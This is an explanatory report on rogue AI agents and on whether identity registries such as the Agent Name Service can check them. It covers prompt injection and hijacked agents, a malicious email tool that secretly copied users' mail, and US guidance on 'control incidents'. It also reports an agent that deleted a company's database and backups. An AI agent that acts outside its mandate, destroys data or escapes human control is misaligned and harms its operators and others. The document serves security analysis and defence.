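# Rogue AI agents on the open internet and whether identity registries can address them

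## What a rogue agent is and what an identity registry promises

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to take actions, such as sending messages, running code or paying for goods, with little human supervision. Its operator is the person or organisation that runs it, and its principal is the person or organisation it acts for. The two may differ. If a shopper sends a software company's agent to buy a kettle, the shopper is the principal, while the company may be the operator. The relying party is the website, company, person or other agent that must decide whether to deal with the agent.

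An identity registry records which agent names belong to whom, so that anyone dealing with an agent can check its claim to a name. GoDaddy, the world's largest registrar of internet domain names, announced such a system on 2 October 2025. GoDaddy (2025) cited a projection that businesses alone would build more than a billion agents within three years, and complained that no standard existed for telling legitimate agents from "unvetted or malicious ones". Travis Muhlestein, its chief technology officer for product and AI, said the company was well placed to help "keep the internet safe from rogue AI agents". Whether a registry can do that depends on what a rogue agent is, and people who use the term disagree about its meaning.

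### Competing definitions of "rogue"

GoDaddy uses "rogue agent" mainly to mean an agent whose origin nobody has checked. In a later release, it offered its registry as protection from "rogue agents or imposter bots". The registry checks an agent's origin by tying its name to an internet domain and confirming who controls that domain. For agents with extended verification, it also confirms the organisation behind the agent.

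Three American agencies, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), use a different definition in voluntary guidance issued on 16 October 2026. The Vanguard USA reports that the guidance is aimed mainly at organisations that train and evaluate highly capable agents. Its central term is the "SI control incident", in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's limits on the task or the controls that keep humans in charge. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that SI stands for "super intelligence", which a recent executive order requires federal agencies to write in place of "artificial intelligence". National Law Review's examples from the guidance include unauthorised payments and unauthorised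 messages to outsiders.

The definition covers only "uninstructed" actions, meaning those that neither the operator nor any "adversarial source" directed. The agencies therefore exclude actions that result from prompt injection or from a backdoored model, which someone has deliberately built to misbehave on a hidden cue.

Prompt injection works because an AI model takes in its operator's instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text and cannot reliably tell them apart. An attacker can put a command in a web page, email or document, and an agent that reads it may carry it out with whatever access its operator gave it. This is why FDD's *Public Comment Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) warned of far greater damage once agents can reach email or bank accounts. Steve Wilson, who co-chairs a security project on generative AI, said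 in @IT's *暴走するAIエージェントにどう気づくか* that experts regard prompt injection as impossible to prevent. Wilson has a commercial interest in the subject, as he is also chief AI officer of Exabeam, the security company that sponsored the article. He said he had built a personal assistant agent with defences he thought were thorough, and that by the next morning Exabeam's own testers had extracted all his personal information. The article does not name their method, so the episode is better evidence of designers' overconfidence than of prompt injection in particular.

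The agencies made this exclusion because a computer system is the target in an ordinary cybersecurity incident, whereas the AI system is the source in a control incident. NIST had already proposed a similar division in slides from May 2026, between AI as the "object" of an attack and AI as the "subject" that causes harm. The Eurasia Review op-ed *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* defends the distinction because different causes may need different investigations, even when the visible damage looks the same.

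A specialist at BeyondTrust, which sells identity security, objected that responders can hardly apply it. According to Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟*, the specialist argued that nobody knows during an incident why the agent is acting as it is, but responders can examine its credentials, permissions and log of actions. That seems right about the first hours, and it is a fair argument for keeping good identity records. But the cause still matters afterwards, when someone has to decide whether to retrain a model or shut out an intruder.

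The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) publishes ranked lists of security risks for software developers. OWASP's own account of rogue agents is closer to the agencies' than to GoDaddy's. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) introduced its list for agents in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*. The tenth entry is "Rogue Agents", which they characterised as "misalignment, concealment, and self-directed action". Hidden prompts that take over an agent's goal, abuse of identities and privileges, and spoofing of messages between agents each have a separate entry. In the same post, they proudly noted that GoDaddy had put OWASP's naming proposal into production. Their list, however, separates rogue agents from the problem that a naming system most plainly addresses.

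Other summaries of the tenth entry make the boundary less clear by including compromised agents. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes "compromised or misaligned" agents that appear legitimate, and Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide* describes "compromised or malicious" agents that act as insider threats. The security company Aikido gives the example of an agent that keeps leaking data after a single prompt injection. Under the American agencies' test, an attacker instructed that agent, so its leaks would not count as a control incident.

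Research on catastrophic risk adds a still larger sense. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, define "loss of control" as a situation in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. The trade press uses "rogue" more loosely. Biometric Update's *Agents are going rogue* applies the word to a break-in reported to Spain's data protection agency, in which an agent found a way to log in, altered personal data and reached invoices. The article leaves open whether somebody sent the agent to do this, and an agent directed by an attacker would have left much the same traces as one acting on its own.

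### Five kinds of rogue agent

"Rogue" is more useful as an umbrella word for five kinds of agent.

An impostor agent claims to belong to someone else. For example, a fraudster's agent might pose as a bank's agent when answering the bank's customers. A criminal agent does harm because its operator wants it to. Biometric Update reports that Google's threat researchers observed a presumed attacker using a chatbot and a group of agents to plan, build and start a mass theft of login credentials in under six hours. A hijacked agent is a legitimate agent that follows an intruder's instructions. In EchoLeak, an example from OWASP's list, hidden prompts could make a workplace assistant leak data.

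An out-of-mandate agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor an attacker told it to take. IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?* reports that in May 2026, an agent working for the software company PocketOS encountered mismatched credentials during a routine job, then erased the company's whole live database and its backups. An ownerless agent has an operator whom nobody can identify or who no longer supervises it. For example, a hobbyist might set up an agent on a rented server, stock it with prepaid credit and forget about it.

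These kinds can overlap, since a criminal has good reason to run an impostor or to make an agent look ownerless. The three main definitions cover some kinds much more fully than others.

| Kind | GoDaddy's "rogue" | The US agencies' "control incident" | OWASP's "Rogue Agents" entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impostor | Yes | Not if it does what its operator wants | Spoofed messages have a separate entry |
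| Criminal | Yes, as "malicious" | No, because its operator instructed it | Only in some summaries |
| Hijacked | Not mentioned | No, because an attacker instructed it | In some summaries; the hijacking itself has a separate entry |
| Out-of-mandate | Not mentioned | Yes | Yes |
| Ownerless | Roughly, as "unvetted" | Only if it also exceeds its task | Not mentioned |

### Four deceptions

A rogue agent that has been hijacked or is acting outside its mandate may do all its damage under its true name. Deception about identity, when it occurs, takes one of four forms, and a registry affects each differently.

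An agent or service can pose as another, and identity registries exist to catch this. The relying party looks up the name in the registry, and the impostor fails the check.

An agent can also pose as a human, with an invented name and perhaps an invented career. Or it can hide that it is an agent by visiting a website as a person with an ordinary browser would, without claiming to be anyone in particular. In both cases, the relying party has no agent name to look up. It could adopt default refusal, a policy of turning away every agent without a verified identity, but it would still have to notice that the visitor was an agent.

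In the remaining kind of deception, the agent is the one deceived. A person or another agent poses as its owner and gives it orders. The agent then needs to check who is talking to it, and a certificate that proves its own name doesn't help it do that.

### Names, keys and certificates

GoDaddy builds its registry from existing web infrastructure. The Domain Name System (DNS) is the worldwide directory that translates a readable domain name, such as example.com, into a computer's numerical address. Changing a domain's DNS entries normally requires the domain holder's consent, so being able to add a requested entry is good evidence that someone controls the domain.

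The directory lists where to find a machine, but the relying party also needs proof that the right machine has answered. Engineers provide this proof with a pair of keys, which are very large, mathematically linked numbers. The holder keeps the private key secret and shares the public key freely. The holder computes a signature from a message and the private key. Anyone with the message, the signature and the public key can then check that the matching private key produced the signature and that nobody has altered the message since. Existing computers would take impractically long to work out the private key from the public one.

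Anyone can generate a pair of keys, including an impostor, so a public key by itself doesn't identify its owner. A certificate is a digital statement that a key belongs to a given name. A certificate authority signs it, and browsers and other software already trust that organisation to check such claims. GoDaddy's system uses certificates in the standard X.509 format.

Suppose an agent claims to be billing.example.com. In a simple version of the check, the relying party first confirms that a trusted authority signed the agent's certificate, that the certificate has not expired, and that the authority has not revoked it. The relying party then sends the agent a random number that it has never used before. The agent signs the number with its private key, and the relying party tests the signature against the public key in the certificate. Because the number is new, an attacker cannot pass the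 check by replaying an earlier exchange. If every step succeeds, the agent has access to the private key that belongs to that name, but someone who had stolen the key would also pass.

American government websites, including NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, carry a banner stating that a .gov website belongs to an official government organisation and that a padlock means the visitor has safely connected to it. The first assurance comes from a rule about who may hold a .gov name, and the second comes from the site's certificate. Most other domain endings have no such rule. Anyone may buy an unclaimed .com name, and a padlock beside it shows only that the visitor has reached the site with that name, not who owns it.

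### Identity, permission and conduct

The whole procedure performs authentication, which means checking that someone is who they claim to be. Authorization is a separate step that establishes what someone may do. CDO Magazine's *NCCoE Targets Agentic AI Risks in 2026 Cybersecurity Roadmap* (2026) reports that NIST's cybersecurity centre treats the two as separate subjects in its plans for 2026. A shop may know whose purchasing agent has arrived but not how much the principal lets it spend or, in Eurasia Review's example, whether it may place an order or only compare offers.

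Parts of the identity industry accept that identity alone is not enough. Andrew Shikiar, who heads the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for login standards, asks for three things in the article that Biometric Update summarises: a verifiable identity for every agent, clear limits on what each transaction authorises, and a way to trace every action to a real person who can withdraw authority. A name registry supplies the first and helps with the third, but the limits have to come from somewhere else.

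Even a known agent with valid permission can behave badly. PocketOS knew whose agent had deleted its database. According to the company's chief executive, the agent had blanket permission to run deletion commands without asking a user to confirm them. Stronger proof of the agent's identity would not have saved the data, because the agent would have passed authentication anyway. Narrower permissions or a required confirmation might have prevented the deletion.

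GoDaddy's wording often does not separate these things clearly. In its 2025 announcement, the company promised a report on each enrolled agent that would confirm the agent's "good standing", a phrase it did not define. In a later release, it presented a badge for distinguishing vetted agents from potentially malicious ones, but the checks it described there cover control of a domain and, at the higher level, the identity of an organisation, not the agent's conduct. The registry's permanent log records the registration, renewal and revocation of names. This can help with attribution, which means finding out after an action which agent did it and who is responsible, but only if some other record connects the action to the name.

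How useful a registry would be in a particular incident therefore depends on who ran the agent, what identity the other side could see at the time, whether a registry would have changed the outcome, and what else would have changed it.

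## The Agent Name Service and the $50,000 invoice

GoDaddy's registry is one implementation of the Agent Name Service (ANS), a proposed standard that several companies now develop together. The proposal's second version includes an example in which a company tells its payment agent to send $50,000 to the agent that handles a supplier's invoices. The payment agent must work out whether the agent that answers belongs to that supplier. This invented case is a fair test of ANS because it comes from the proposal itself and involves an impostor, the kind of rogue agent a naming system should handle best.

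### From a paper to a Linux Foundation project

ANS began in May 2025, when *Agent Name Service (ANS)* (Huang, Narajala and colleagues, 2025) proposed a universal directory that agents could use to find one another and check one another's identity. The researchers submitted the design as an Internet-Draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. Internet-Drafts are working documents that lapse after six months unless updated.

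GoDaddy turned the idea into a working registry. GoDaddy's *Building trust at internet scale* describes an agent name with six parts. Changing any part, even for a minor version update, requires a new name, and the registry immediately revokes the old name's certificate. Scott Courtney, a vice-president of engineering at GoDaddy, said in a joint release with Hashgraph Online (HOL), a partner in the project, that the Agent Name Service (ANS) had been "running in production since November 2025". GoDaddy now calls its implementation Agent Identity, according to its *Discover Verified*.

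The second version came from a group that included GoDaddy, Cisco and OWASP. *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)* (Courtney, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) shortened the name to three parts, gave each agent two certificates and replaced a loosely sketched registry with a cryptographic log. As of June, the latest revision in the IETF's records was dated 13 April 2026; it expired on 15 October. Those records list Courtney and colleagues as individual authors and show no publication stream, so the draft had not become an official IETF project. It's FOSS's *Agent Name Service is Now Part of The Linux Foundation* mentions a follow-up in October but notes that drafts of this kind have no formal standing at the IETF.

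Meanwhile, the Linux Foundation (2026), a non-profit organisation that hosts open-source projects, announced in June that it intended to take on ANS, and it launched the project on 10 November. The foundation calls the specification "formalized" and says it now consists of seven documents governed by a technical steering committee. However, the project's website, Agent Name Service's *Verifiable identity for AI agents*, labels the published specifications "drafts under active development". Developers can already download the software and run a registry on their own machines, but the rules are likely to change.

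Adoption is at an early stage. Eleven organisations support the project, including GoDaddy, Cloudflare, Salesforce and DigiCert. AGNTCY, another Linux Foundation project, has an agent directory that can verify ANS identities. ANS Finder, a search tool, has passed the conformance tests of a separate discovery standard. None of this shows how many agents have registered, or how many shops, banks and suppliers check an agent's name before doing business with it. The number of businesses that check matters most for the invoice, because a registry can protect a payment agent only if that agent consults it.

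### Finding an agent and verifying it

A payment agent has to find the supplier's agent before it can check who runs it. A separate standard, DNS for AI Discovery (DNS-AID), covers this first step. Help Net Security's *DNS-AID lets AI agents find and verify each other through DNS* explains that the standard is a naming convention for ordinary DNS records. An organisation publishes a record under a name such as `_chatbot._mcp._agents.example.com`. The record gives the language the agent uses, the port it listens on and a document that describes its abilities. Other agents can look it up by name, search by ability or read through the domain's index. The domain holder signs the records with DNSSEC, which lets readers detect forged DNS answers.

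Infoblox, which is advancing DNS-AID, and GoDaddy present that standard and ANS as complementary in Express Computer's *Infoblox and GoDaddy push open standards for AI Agent Discovery and Verification*. In the Linux Foundation's announcement of the DNS-AID project, Courtney described ANS as an added layer of verification and identification. The overlap between the standards has since grown. It's FOSS reports that the main ANS records now use the DNS-AID format. ANS adds one record of its own, which points to the agent's entry in the public log.

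Courtney and colleagues write that DNS-AID tells a client where to connect, while ANS tells it whether to trust the agent. The claim about ANS is too strong. ANS supplies a name, and somebody else can then decide whether to trust it. Elsewhere in the draft, they state that the body that registers agents "does not evaluate whether the agent is well-governed or well-behaved".

Other companies offer their own systems. *Agent Identity and Discovery (AID)* (Nemethi, 2026) proposes a different DNS record that shows where a domain's agent is and which protocol to use, along with a test that the agent holds the expected key. Identity Digital (2026), another domain company, promotes DNSid, which it compares to a birth certificate. DNSid is meant to keep the same link between an agent and its owner after someone modifies or transfers the agent, whereas ANS gives every version a new name. If several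 of these systems survive, a payment agent will also need to know which one its supplier uses.

### How version 2 registers an agent

Courtney and colleagues describe how an imaginary customer-support agent at support.example.com would be registered. Its operator sends a request to a registration authority, the organisation that enrols agents. The operator must supply a domain, a version number, at least one address at which the agent answers, and a request for an identity certificate. Courtney and colleagues deliberately kept these requirements low.

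The registration authority then checks whether the operator controls the domain. It uses ACME, the automated procedure many websites already use to get certificates. The authority issues a challenge, and the operator answers by putting a particular value in the domain's DNS records or at a set location on its website.

If the operator passes, the agent receives two certificates. A public certificate authority issues the server certificate, which covers support.example.com and can remain the same when the software changes. A private certificate authority issues the identity certificate, which covers the agent's full ANS name, `ans://v1.5.0.support.example.com`. That name includes the version number, 1.5.0. Under the draft, any change to the agent's software or abilities requires a new version number, a new registration and a new identity certificate. A software kit reduces this to a single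 command. Version 2 drops GoDaddy's earlier rule of immediate revocation, so old and new versions of an agent can both be active, with no deadline for retiring the old one.

A private authority has to issue the identity certificate because industry rules forbid public authorities to include a name in this format. A relying party must therefore first install the private authority's root certificate, which amounts to deciding to trust that authority. In return, when one ANS agent calls another, each side learns the other's name, because the caller also presents a certificate. When a browser visits a website, usually only the site proves its name.

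The operator creates and keeps the agent's private keys. The registration authority never handles them, so a break-in there would not directly expose them.

### The public log

The registration authority writes the registration into a transparency log before it hands over the certificates. Courtney and colleagues call this logging step the "point of no return". The log is a public record that accepts new entries and lets readers detect any change to old ones.

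The log depends on hashes, which are short, fixed-length fingerprints calculated from data. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different pieces of data with the same hash. The log's software hashes every entry, then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair. It repeats this until one hash remains. The log operator signs and publishes this last hash, called the root.

Suppose a log has eight entries, and a payment agent wants to check whether the third is in it. The agent hashes the third entry, and the log operator sends it the hash of the fourth, the combined hash of entries one and two, and the combined hash of entries five to eight. The agent combines its own hash with each of these in turn to calculate a root. If this matches the signed root, the entry is in the log, and the agent did not have to download the other seven.

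This is an inclusion proof. For a log of *n* entries, it requires log₂ *n* hashes, rounded up. Since 2³⁰ is about 1.07 billion, a log with a billion entries needs about 30 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 960 bytes in total, which agrees with the draft's figure of less than a kilobyte. A related calculation, the consistency proof, shows that a newer log still contains everything in an older one.

These proofs show that an entry exists and that nobody has rewritten it, but not that it was true when the registration authority wrote it.

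### Bronze, Silver and Gold

A relying party can choose among three levels of checking. For Bronze, it validates the agent's server certificate as a browser would. For Silver, it also checks that the certificate matches the fingerprint in the domain's DNS records. An attacker who had tricked a certificate authority into issuing a false certificate for the supplier's domain would also have to alter the supplier's DNS records. For Gold, the relying party also confirms that the agent's registration is in the log.

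Despite their names, the tiers describe what the relying party checked, not a grade that the agent earned. Two companies can therefore reach different tiers with the same agent.

A check can also drop to a lower tier. If the domain's DNS records lack valid DNSSEC signatures, the relying party must rely on the certificate alone. If it cannot reach the log, it performs a Silver check instead and records the downgrade. An attacker who could block access to the log might weaken a Gold check this way, although an agent can prevent this by carrying a signed receipt from the log. A company could also tell its payment agent to hold any large transfer after a downgrade.

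### Monitoring and revocation

After registration, a monitoring service compares the agent's live DNS records and published description with the record in the log. The draft sets a target of 24 hours for detecting a DNS change. The monitor can report a mismatch but cannot remove the agent. The registration authority must wait until more than one monitor has reported the problem, then check the evidence itself. If it confirms the problem, it first suppresses the agent, and search services that follow the log remove the agent from their listings. The authority can reverse a suppression but not a revocation. Once it revokes an identity certificate, the change should appear in the public revocation records in less than five minutes.

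Courtney and colleagues present these times as requirements and report no measurements of a running system. Even if an operator met every requirement, someone about to send money would have little protection, because the five minutes begin only when the registration authority revokes the certificate. That could be a day or more after the DNS change, and the $50,000 might be gone by then.

The draft also requires a registration authority to handle at least 1,000 registrations an hour, and it anticipates that many authorities will share the work. At that minimum rate, a single authority would take about 114 years to register the billion agents in GoDaddy's publicity once, and each software change would add another registration.

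### The look-alike supplier

In the paper's example, an attacker registers a look-alike domain, payments-supplier.example.com, and obtains a valid certificate for it. This report assumes that the real supplier uses supplier.example.com and that the two domains have separate owners.

If the attacker's agent claims to be supplier.example.com, it fails at Bronze because it has no valid certificate for that name and doesn't hold the matching private key. This is a strength, though ordinary web certificates already provide the same protection when the payment agent contacts the supplier.

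The attacker could more easily register the look-alike domain under its own name. Courtney and colleagues do not apply their three tiers to this case, but one can infer the results from their rules.

| Check | What the attacker can show | Result, inferred from the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Control of the look-alike domain | Accepted |
| Bronze | A valid certificate for the look-alike domain | Pass |
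| Silver | A matching fingerprint in DNS records that the attacker signed | Pass |
| Gold | A genuine log entry for the look-alike name | Pass |
| Monitoring | Live records that agree with the log | Nothing to report |

The attacker passes because every statement it makes is true. It controls payments-supplier.example.com, and it registered version 1.0.0 of an agent there. Courtney and colleagues object that the most common kind of web certificate "proves only that someone controls the domain". But the only identity check they require at registration also proves only control of the domain. The attacker could look more trustworthy than the supplier. If the supplier has never registered with ANS or signed its DNS records, the payment agent can verify it only at Bronze, while the attacker offers Gold. Fraudsters already exploit this weakness with look-alike websites that have valid certificates.

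The payment agent would catch the fraud if it had the supplier's name in advance. Its company could take supplier.example.com from a signed contract and forbid the agent to pay anyone else. The look-alike would then fail a simple comparison of names. The certificates would still help by showing that whoever answered at the right name held the right key. But the comparison would not help if the name arrived in the same message as the payment instruction, because the attacker could have written both. The company would also need a safe way to handle a notice that the supplier has moved to a new domain.

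A Legal Entity Identifier (LEI), an internationally standardised code that stays the same whichever domains an organisation uses, could also help. If the contract included the supplier's LEI, the payment agent could look for it in the registration. But the draft makes the LEI optional. The codes are also public, so a fraudster could copy the supplier's code into its own request, and somebody would have to confirm that the applicant represents that company. Courtney and colleagues provide for a separate check of organisations "when applicable", but they don't set out its steps. An attacker with a shell company might also pass that check honestly under its own LEI, so the payment agent would still need to know which code to expect.

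The remaining possibility is a reputation score. The draft leaves this to independent services, which would combine an agent's log entries with outside evidence, such as completed transactions and disputes. A look-alike domain registered last week would have almost no history, so a payment agent could refuse to send it $50,000. That would probably stop a hasty fraud, but it would also turn away honest new suppliers, and a patient criminal could first build up a record with small, genuine sales. The draft leaves the scoring method to a companion specification, so its accuracy is unknown.

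In this case, a criminal ran the impostor, and the payment agent received a genuine name that belonged to the criminal, not the supplier. Registration alone would not have changed the outcome. The theft probably would have been prevented by a list of approved payees, or by a rule that someone must phone the supplier, on a number already on file, before the first payment to a new name. ANS might help more after the theft, because the log would show when the domain's agent was registered and through which authority. But the minimum registration does not require a legal identity, so investigators might find only a domain that the thief bought with false details.

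### Declared versions and running software

Jared Sine, GoDaddy's chief strategy and legal officer, makes a broader claim for ANS in *AI agents still have a trust problem. The solution is waiting* (2026). He writes that ANS lets every business verify who operates an agent and "whether its software matches its registered version". The Linux Foundation had made a similar claim in June, writing in its announcement that users could verify whether an agent's "code and operational history remain authentic and unchanged".

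The April draft does not support this. Courtney and colleagues write that their system can "prove which version was declared and when", but the operator declares the version. The registration authority can hash a description of the agent, which may cover its name, addresses and functions, and store that hash in the log. A monitor can then detect later changes to the published description. Neither the authority nor the monitor hashes the running program, the AI model behind it or the operator's instructions to the model.

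An operator that follows the rules will register each change, so its customers can see that a new version exists. But a dishonest operator can change the software without updating the registration. The draft's introduction describes this problem, using the example of a supplier that passes a security audit and then quietly updates its model. Its registration rule makes the silent update a violation, but nothing in the registration process would reveal it. Agents may also publish a list of their software components, but in the draft's example this is not independent evidence, because the operator issues the list itself.

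Sine imagines a supplier buying a procurement agent that its customers use to compare suppliers. The new owner keeps the software and domain name the same but nudges the agent to recommend the supplier's products. If the software really is the same, even a perfect comparison with the registered version would show no difference.

A check on ownership might work better. Under the draft's rules, the registration authority retests control of the domain at every renewal and version change, and a monitor checks the registration data for a new domain holder. If the authority detects a change of control, it must revoke the old registration. But if the supplier bought the company that runs the agent, that company could remain the registered holder, with the same LEI, and neither check would necessarily detect the sale.

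Under future work, Courtney and colleagues name two techniques that "would close the application integrity gap". One uses a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that can measure the program it has loaded and sign that measurement. A relying party could then compare it with the registered one. The other uses a zero-knowledge proof, which would let the operator prove that a particular program produced a result without revealing the program's private details.

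Neither would be easy to apply to an agent that sends its questions to another company's AI model, since the operator may not control or even know exactly which model answers. They also would not detect prompt injection, because the hijacked agent still runs its registered program.

Sine also writes that ANS would let agents confirm what other agents "are authorized to do". But according to the project's own website, ANS establishes identity, and applications decide what other agents may do. Under the draft, when an agent acts for a person, a separate delegation token carries that person's permission. The Linux Foundation's launch announcement in November made a narrower claim, describing the monitoring of identity records for unauthorised changes. Sine's article repeated the broader claim nine days later.

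### An open standard with a dominant founder

The case for ANS does not depend on those claims. It's FOSS explains that each platform currently identifies agents in its own way, and a service that receives a request has no standard way to learn whom the agent represents. Sine fears that if this continues, agents will work well only with their own platform's preferred merchants and payment companies. ANS would instead use domain names that many businesses already own and a directory that already handles more than 100 million queries a second. Wei Chen of Infoblox praises it for having "no proprietary namespace and no gatekeeper".

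Its division into layers is also sensible, with the draft covering only identity. Auditors can add evidence about an operator's security practices, perhaps once a year, while reputation services can update their scores within seconds. A relying party can combine the evidence as it likes. All these services need a stable name to attach their findings to, and with a common standard, they wouldn't each have to invent one. Dane Knecht, Cloudflare's chief technology officer, is suitably modest in calling ANS "one way" to address the identity problem.

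The promise that nobody will control the system is harder to assess. The draft allows any organisation to run a registration authority or a log, but it also allows one organisation to run both. Courtney and colleagues acknowledge that a compromised organisation running both could forge entries with no independent check, and that their safeguards also fail if the operators of a registration authority and a log collude.

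Their main reply is to publish the log's root hash at intervals on a public ledger that neither operator controls. If the operators later altered an old entry, the log's root hash would no longer match the published one. This protects the log's history but does not help if an entry was false from the start. Suppose a corrupt authority registered an agent for supplier.example.com for a thief and logged the event. The ledger would preserve a commitment to a false record. The supplier could discover the entry by watching the log for its own name, but only if the log operator showed everyone the full contents. The GoDaddy and HOL proposal puts only the root hashes on the ledger and keeps the entries elsewhere.

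The draft offers two more defences. The first bars the registration authority from editing the certificate fingerprints in an agent's DNS records, so a corrupt authority could not forge those as well. This works best when different companies run the authority and the DNS. GoDaddy sells domain names, DNS and certificates, so a customer that bought everything from GoDaddy would depend on one company for checks that the draft treats as separate. The second defence would let an agent register with one company's authority and have another company's log record it. That would be a real improvement, but the draft lists a network of multiple authorities under future work.

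The steering committee has a similar imbalance. GoDaddy employees hold three of its first five seats, according to It's FOSS. Ken Huang, lead author of the original paper, and Michael Kantor, president of Hashgraph Online, hold the other two. The committee must hold its first election within 12 months, and after that no company may hold half or more of the seats. Until then, GoDaddy's employees can outvote the other two members on a standard that GoDaddy has a commercial reason to promote.

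That reason is clear from slides that GoDaddy prepared for a 2026 meeting of the domain industry. *ANS* (Bladel, 2026) compares a forecast of more than a billion agents by 2030 with the roughly 350 million domain names that exist today. The comparison suggests a large new market, but it exaggerates likely sales because a business that owns example.com can create support.example.com and thousands of similar names without buying another domain. Certificate companies could also benefit, since the draft gives agents a higher identity score if their operators obtain certificates that involve a check of the organisation. Such checks have security value, so a commercial interest does not make the design wrong, but it gives outsiders a reason to test the publicity against the specification.

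In an example from Bladel's slides, a family lets an AI agent book a holiday and take the payment. At the airport there are no tickets, and the money and the agent have disappeared. Bladel concludes that the infrastructure to prevent this does not exist. Even under the April draft, the fraudulent agent could have registered its own domain and passed a Gold check on the day it took the family's money.

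## The counterfeit email tool postmark-mcp

The look-alike supplier is a made-up example, but postmark-mcp was a real counterfeit. In September 2025, somebody published this tool, which let AI agents send email through Postmark, a service that delivers companies' automated messages. Postmark had not made the tool, which worked normally at first and then began sending a hidden copy of its users' outgoing mail to an outside address.

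The impostor was a tool that agents used, not an agent. The agents followed their users' orders throughout, and no injected text hijacked them. The relying party was the developer who decided to install the tool, and who needed protection against its use of someone else's name and, two days later, against a change in the software.

### How the tool copied the mail

An AI model can draft an email, but another program has to send it. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a widely used standard for connecting agents to such programs. Developers call these programs MCP servers, although many run on the user's own computer. When an agent connects to a server, it receives a list of the server's tools, with a description of each tool and the inputs the agent must supply.

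Postmark offered a genuine MCP server on GitHub, a site where developers share code. Postmark's *Teaching AI to speak email with our new MCP server* explains that a user gave the server an access token for a Postmark account, and the agent could then send mail on request. Koi, the security company that discovered the fraud, reports that the counterfeiter copied this code and published it on npm, the public registry for JavaScript packages. Version 1.0.16 of the counterfeit added one line that blind-copied emails to an address at giftshop.club.

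The agent could not see this happen. Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* (2025) reproduces the code of a later release, 1.0.18, in which the sending tool takes a recipient, a subject and a text from the agent, adds the extra address itself and returns a success message. Koi wrote that postmark-mcp copied every email, but in Snyk's listing a second tool, which sends messages built from a stored template, does not add the address. Companies often send invoices and password resets from templates, so some of those that Koi worried about may not have been copied.

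Postmark's servers delivered the copies. The counterfeit added the extra address to the request it sent Postmark with the user's valid access token. Snyk advised companies to block giftshop.club on their networks, but blocking it on the user's computer would not have stopped the copies, because that computer only had to contact Postmark.

### Ten days on npm

The postmark-mcp package was harmless for about two days before it turned malicious, whereas Koi's account suggests a long deception in which developers first came to depend on the tool. Snyk dates version 1.0.0 to 15 September 2025 and version 1.0.18 to 17 September. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* also dates version 1.0.16 to 17 September. Koi published its findings on 25 September, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails*, and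 by then the package was no longer on npm.

The number of victims is much less certain. Koi reported 1,500 downloads a week, while ThaiCERT gives a total of just over 1,643. Both can be right only if nearly all the downloads fell within one week. Koi assumed that a fifth of the weekly downloads were in active use, giving 300 organisations, and that each sent 10 to 50 emails a day. That would mean 3,000 to 15,000 stolen emails a day. Koi said it was guessing, and the true figure could be much lower.

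When Koi contacted the developer, the developer gave no explanation but deleted the package. Copies that people had already installed kept running. Postmark said in a security alert that it had no involvement and had never published its MCP server on npm before the incident. It told users to remove the counterfeit, search their email logs and consider replacing any passwords or keys that had been sent by email.

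### The borrowed name

A developer who looked up postmark-mcp on npm would have found several reassuring signs. Postmark's real library was also on npm, under the name postmark, and had 340,191 weekly downloads, so postmark-mcp looked like a companion to it. The account that published the counterfeit, phanpak, owned 31 other packages. Koi linked the account to a software engineer in Paris who used his real name and had a history of legitimate projects.

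The package's author field gave another name, Jabal Torres. Someone with that name signed Postmark's 2026 article about its MCP server, so the counterfeiter probably copied the code and left the real author's name in it. A careful developer who searched for the listed author might have found a real Postmark employee and felt safer.

The official MCP registry addresses this weakness. According to SafeDep's *The State of MCP Registries*, the registry stores descriptions and installation instructions, while the software stays on npm and similar sites. The registry's maintainers announced a preview on 8 September 2025, a week before the counterfeit appeared.

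The Model Context Protocol project's rules require publishers to prove control of a name before they can use it. A publisher who logs in through GitHub can use names that begin with that account, such as `io.github.alice/weather-server`. A publisher who proves control of a domain, much as an ANS operator does, can use names that begin with the domain in reverse. Postmark's website is postmarkapp.com, so only someone who controlled that domain could register a name beginning with `com.postmarkapp/`.

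The registry also checks that an npm package contains the same server name as its registry entry, according to Model Context Protocol's *Package Types*. This prevents a stranger from registering someone else's package as their own.

The counterfeiter would have failed to register `com.postmarkapp/postmark-mcp`, but `io.github.phanpak/postmark-mcp` would have been a truthful name that the registry had no reason to reject. The Model Context Protocol moderation policy permits servers that do the same thing as other servers, and it warns users to "assume minimal-to-no moderation". The maintainers remove malware, but only after someone recognises it.

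A developer could also have bypassed the registry, since a single command, `npx postmark-mcp`, fetched the package from npm and ran it. The registry could have prevented the installation only if Postmark had registered its server, the developer's software had refused unregistered servers, and the developer had known which prefix belonged to Postmark. The payment agent in the ANS example failed to meet the last of these conditions.

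A directory could take on that work by admitting only official tools. GitHub's own registry does this, and UpGuard, a security vendor, counts about 57 servers in it. UpGuard counts more than 3,500 on Smithery, a community directory, and classes 92% of those as unverified. GitHub's policy would have kept the counterfeit out, but it also excludes nearly all other tools.

Sometimes there is no official tool for a registry to admit. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, a 2025 paper, found two unofficial packages, slack-mcp-server and slack-mcp-server-v2, when the messaging company Slack had no MCP server of its own. The paper does not accuse either package of wrongdoing, but a user could easily mistake one for Slack's.

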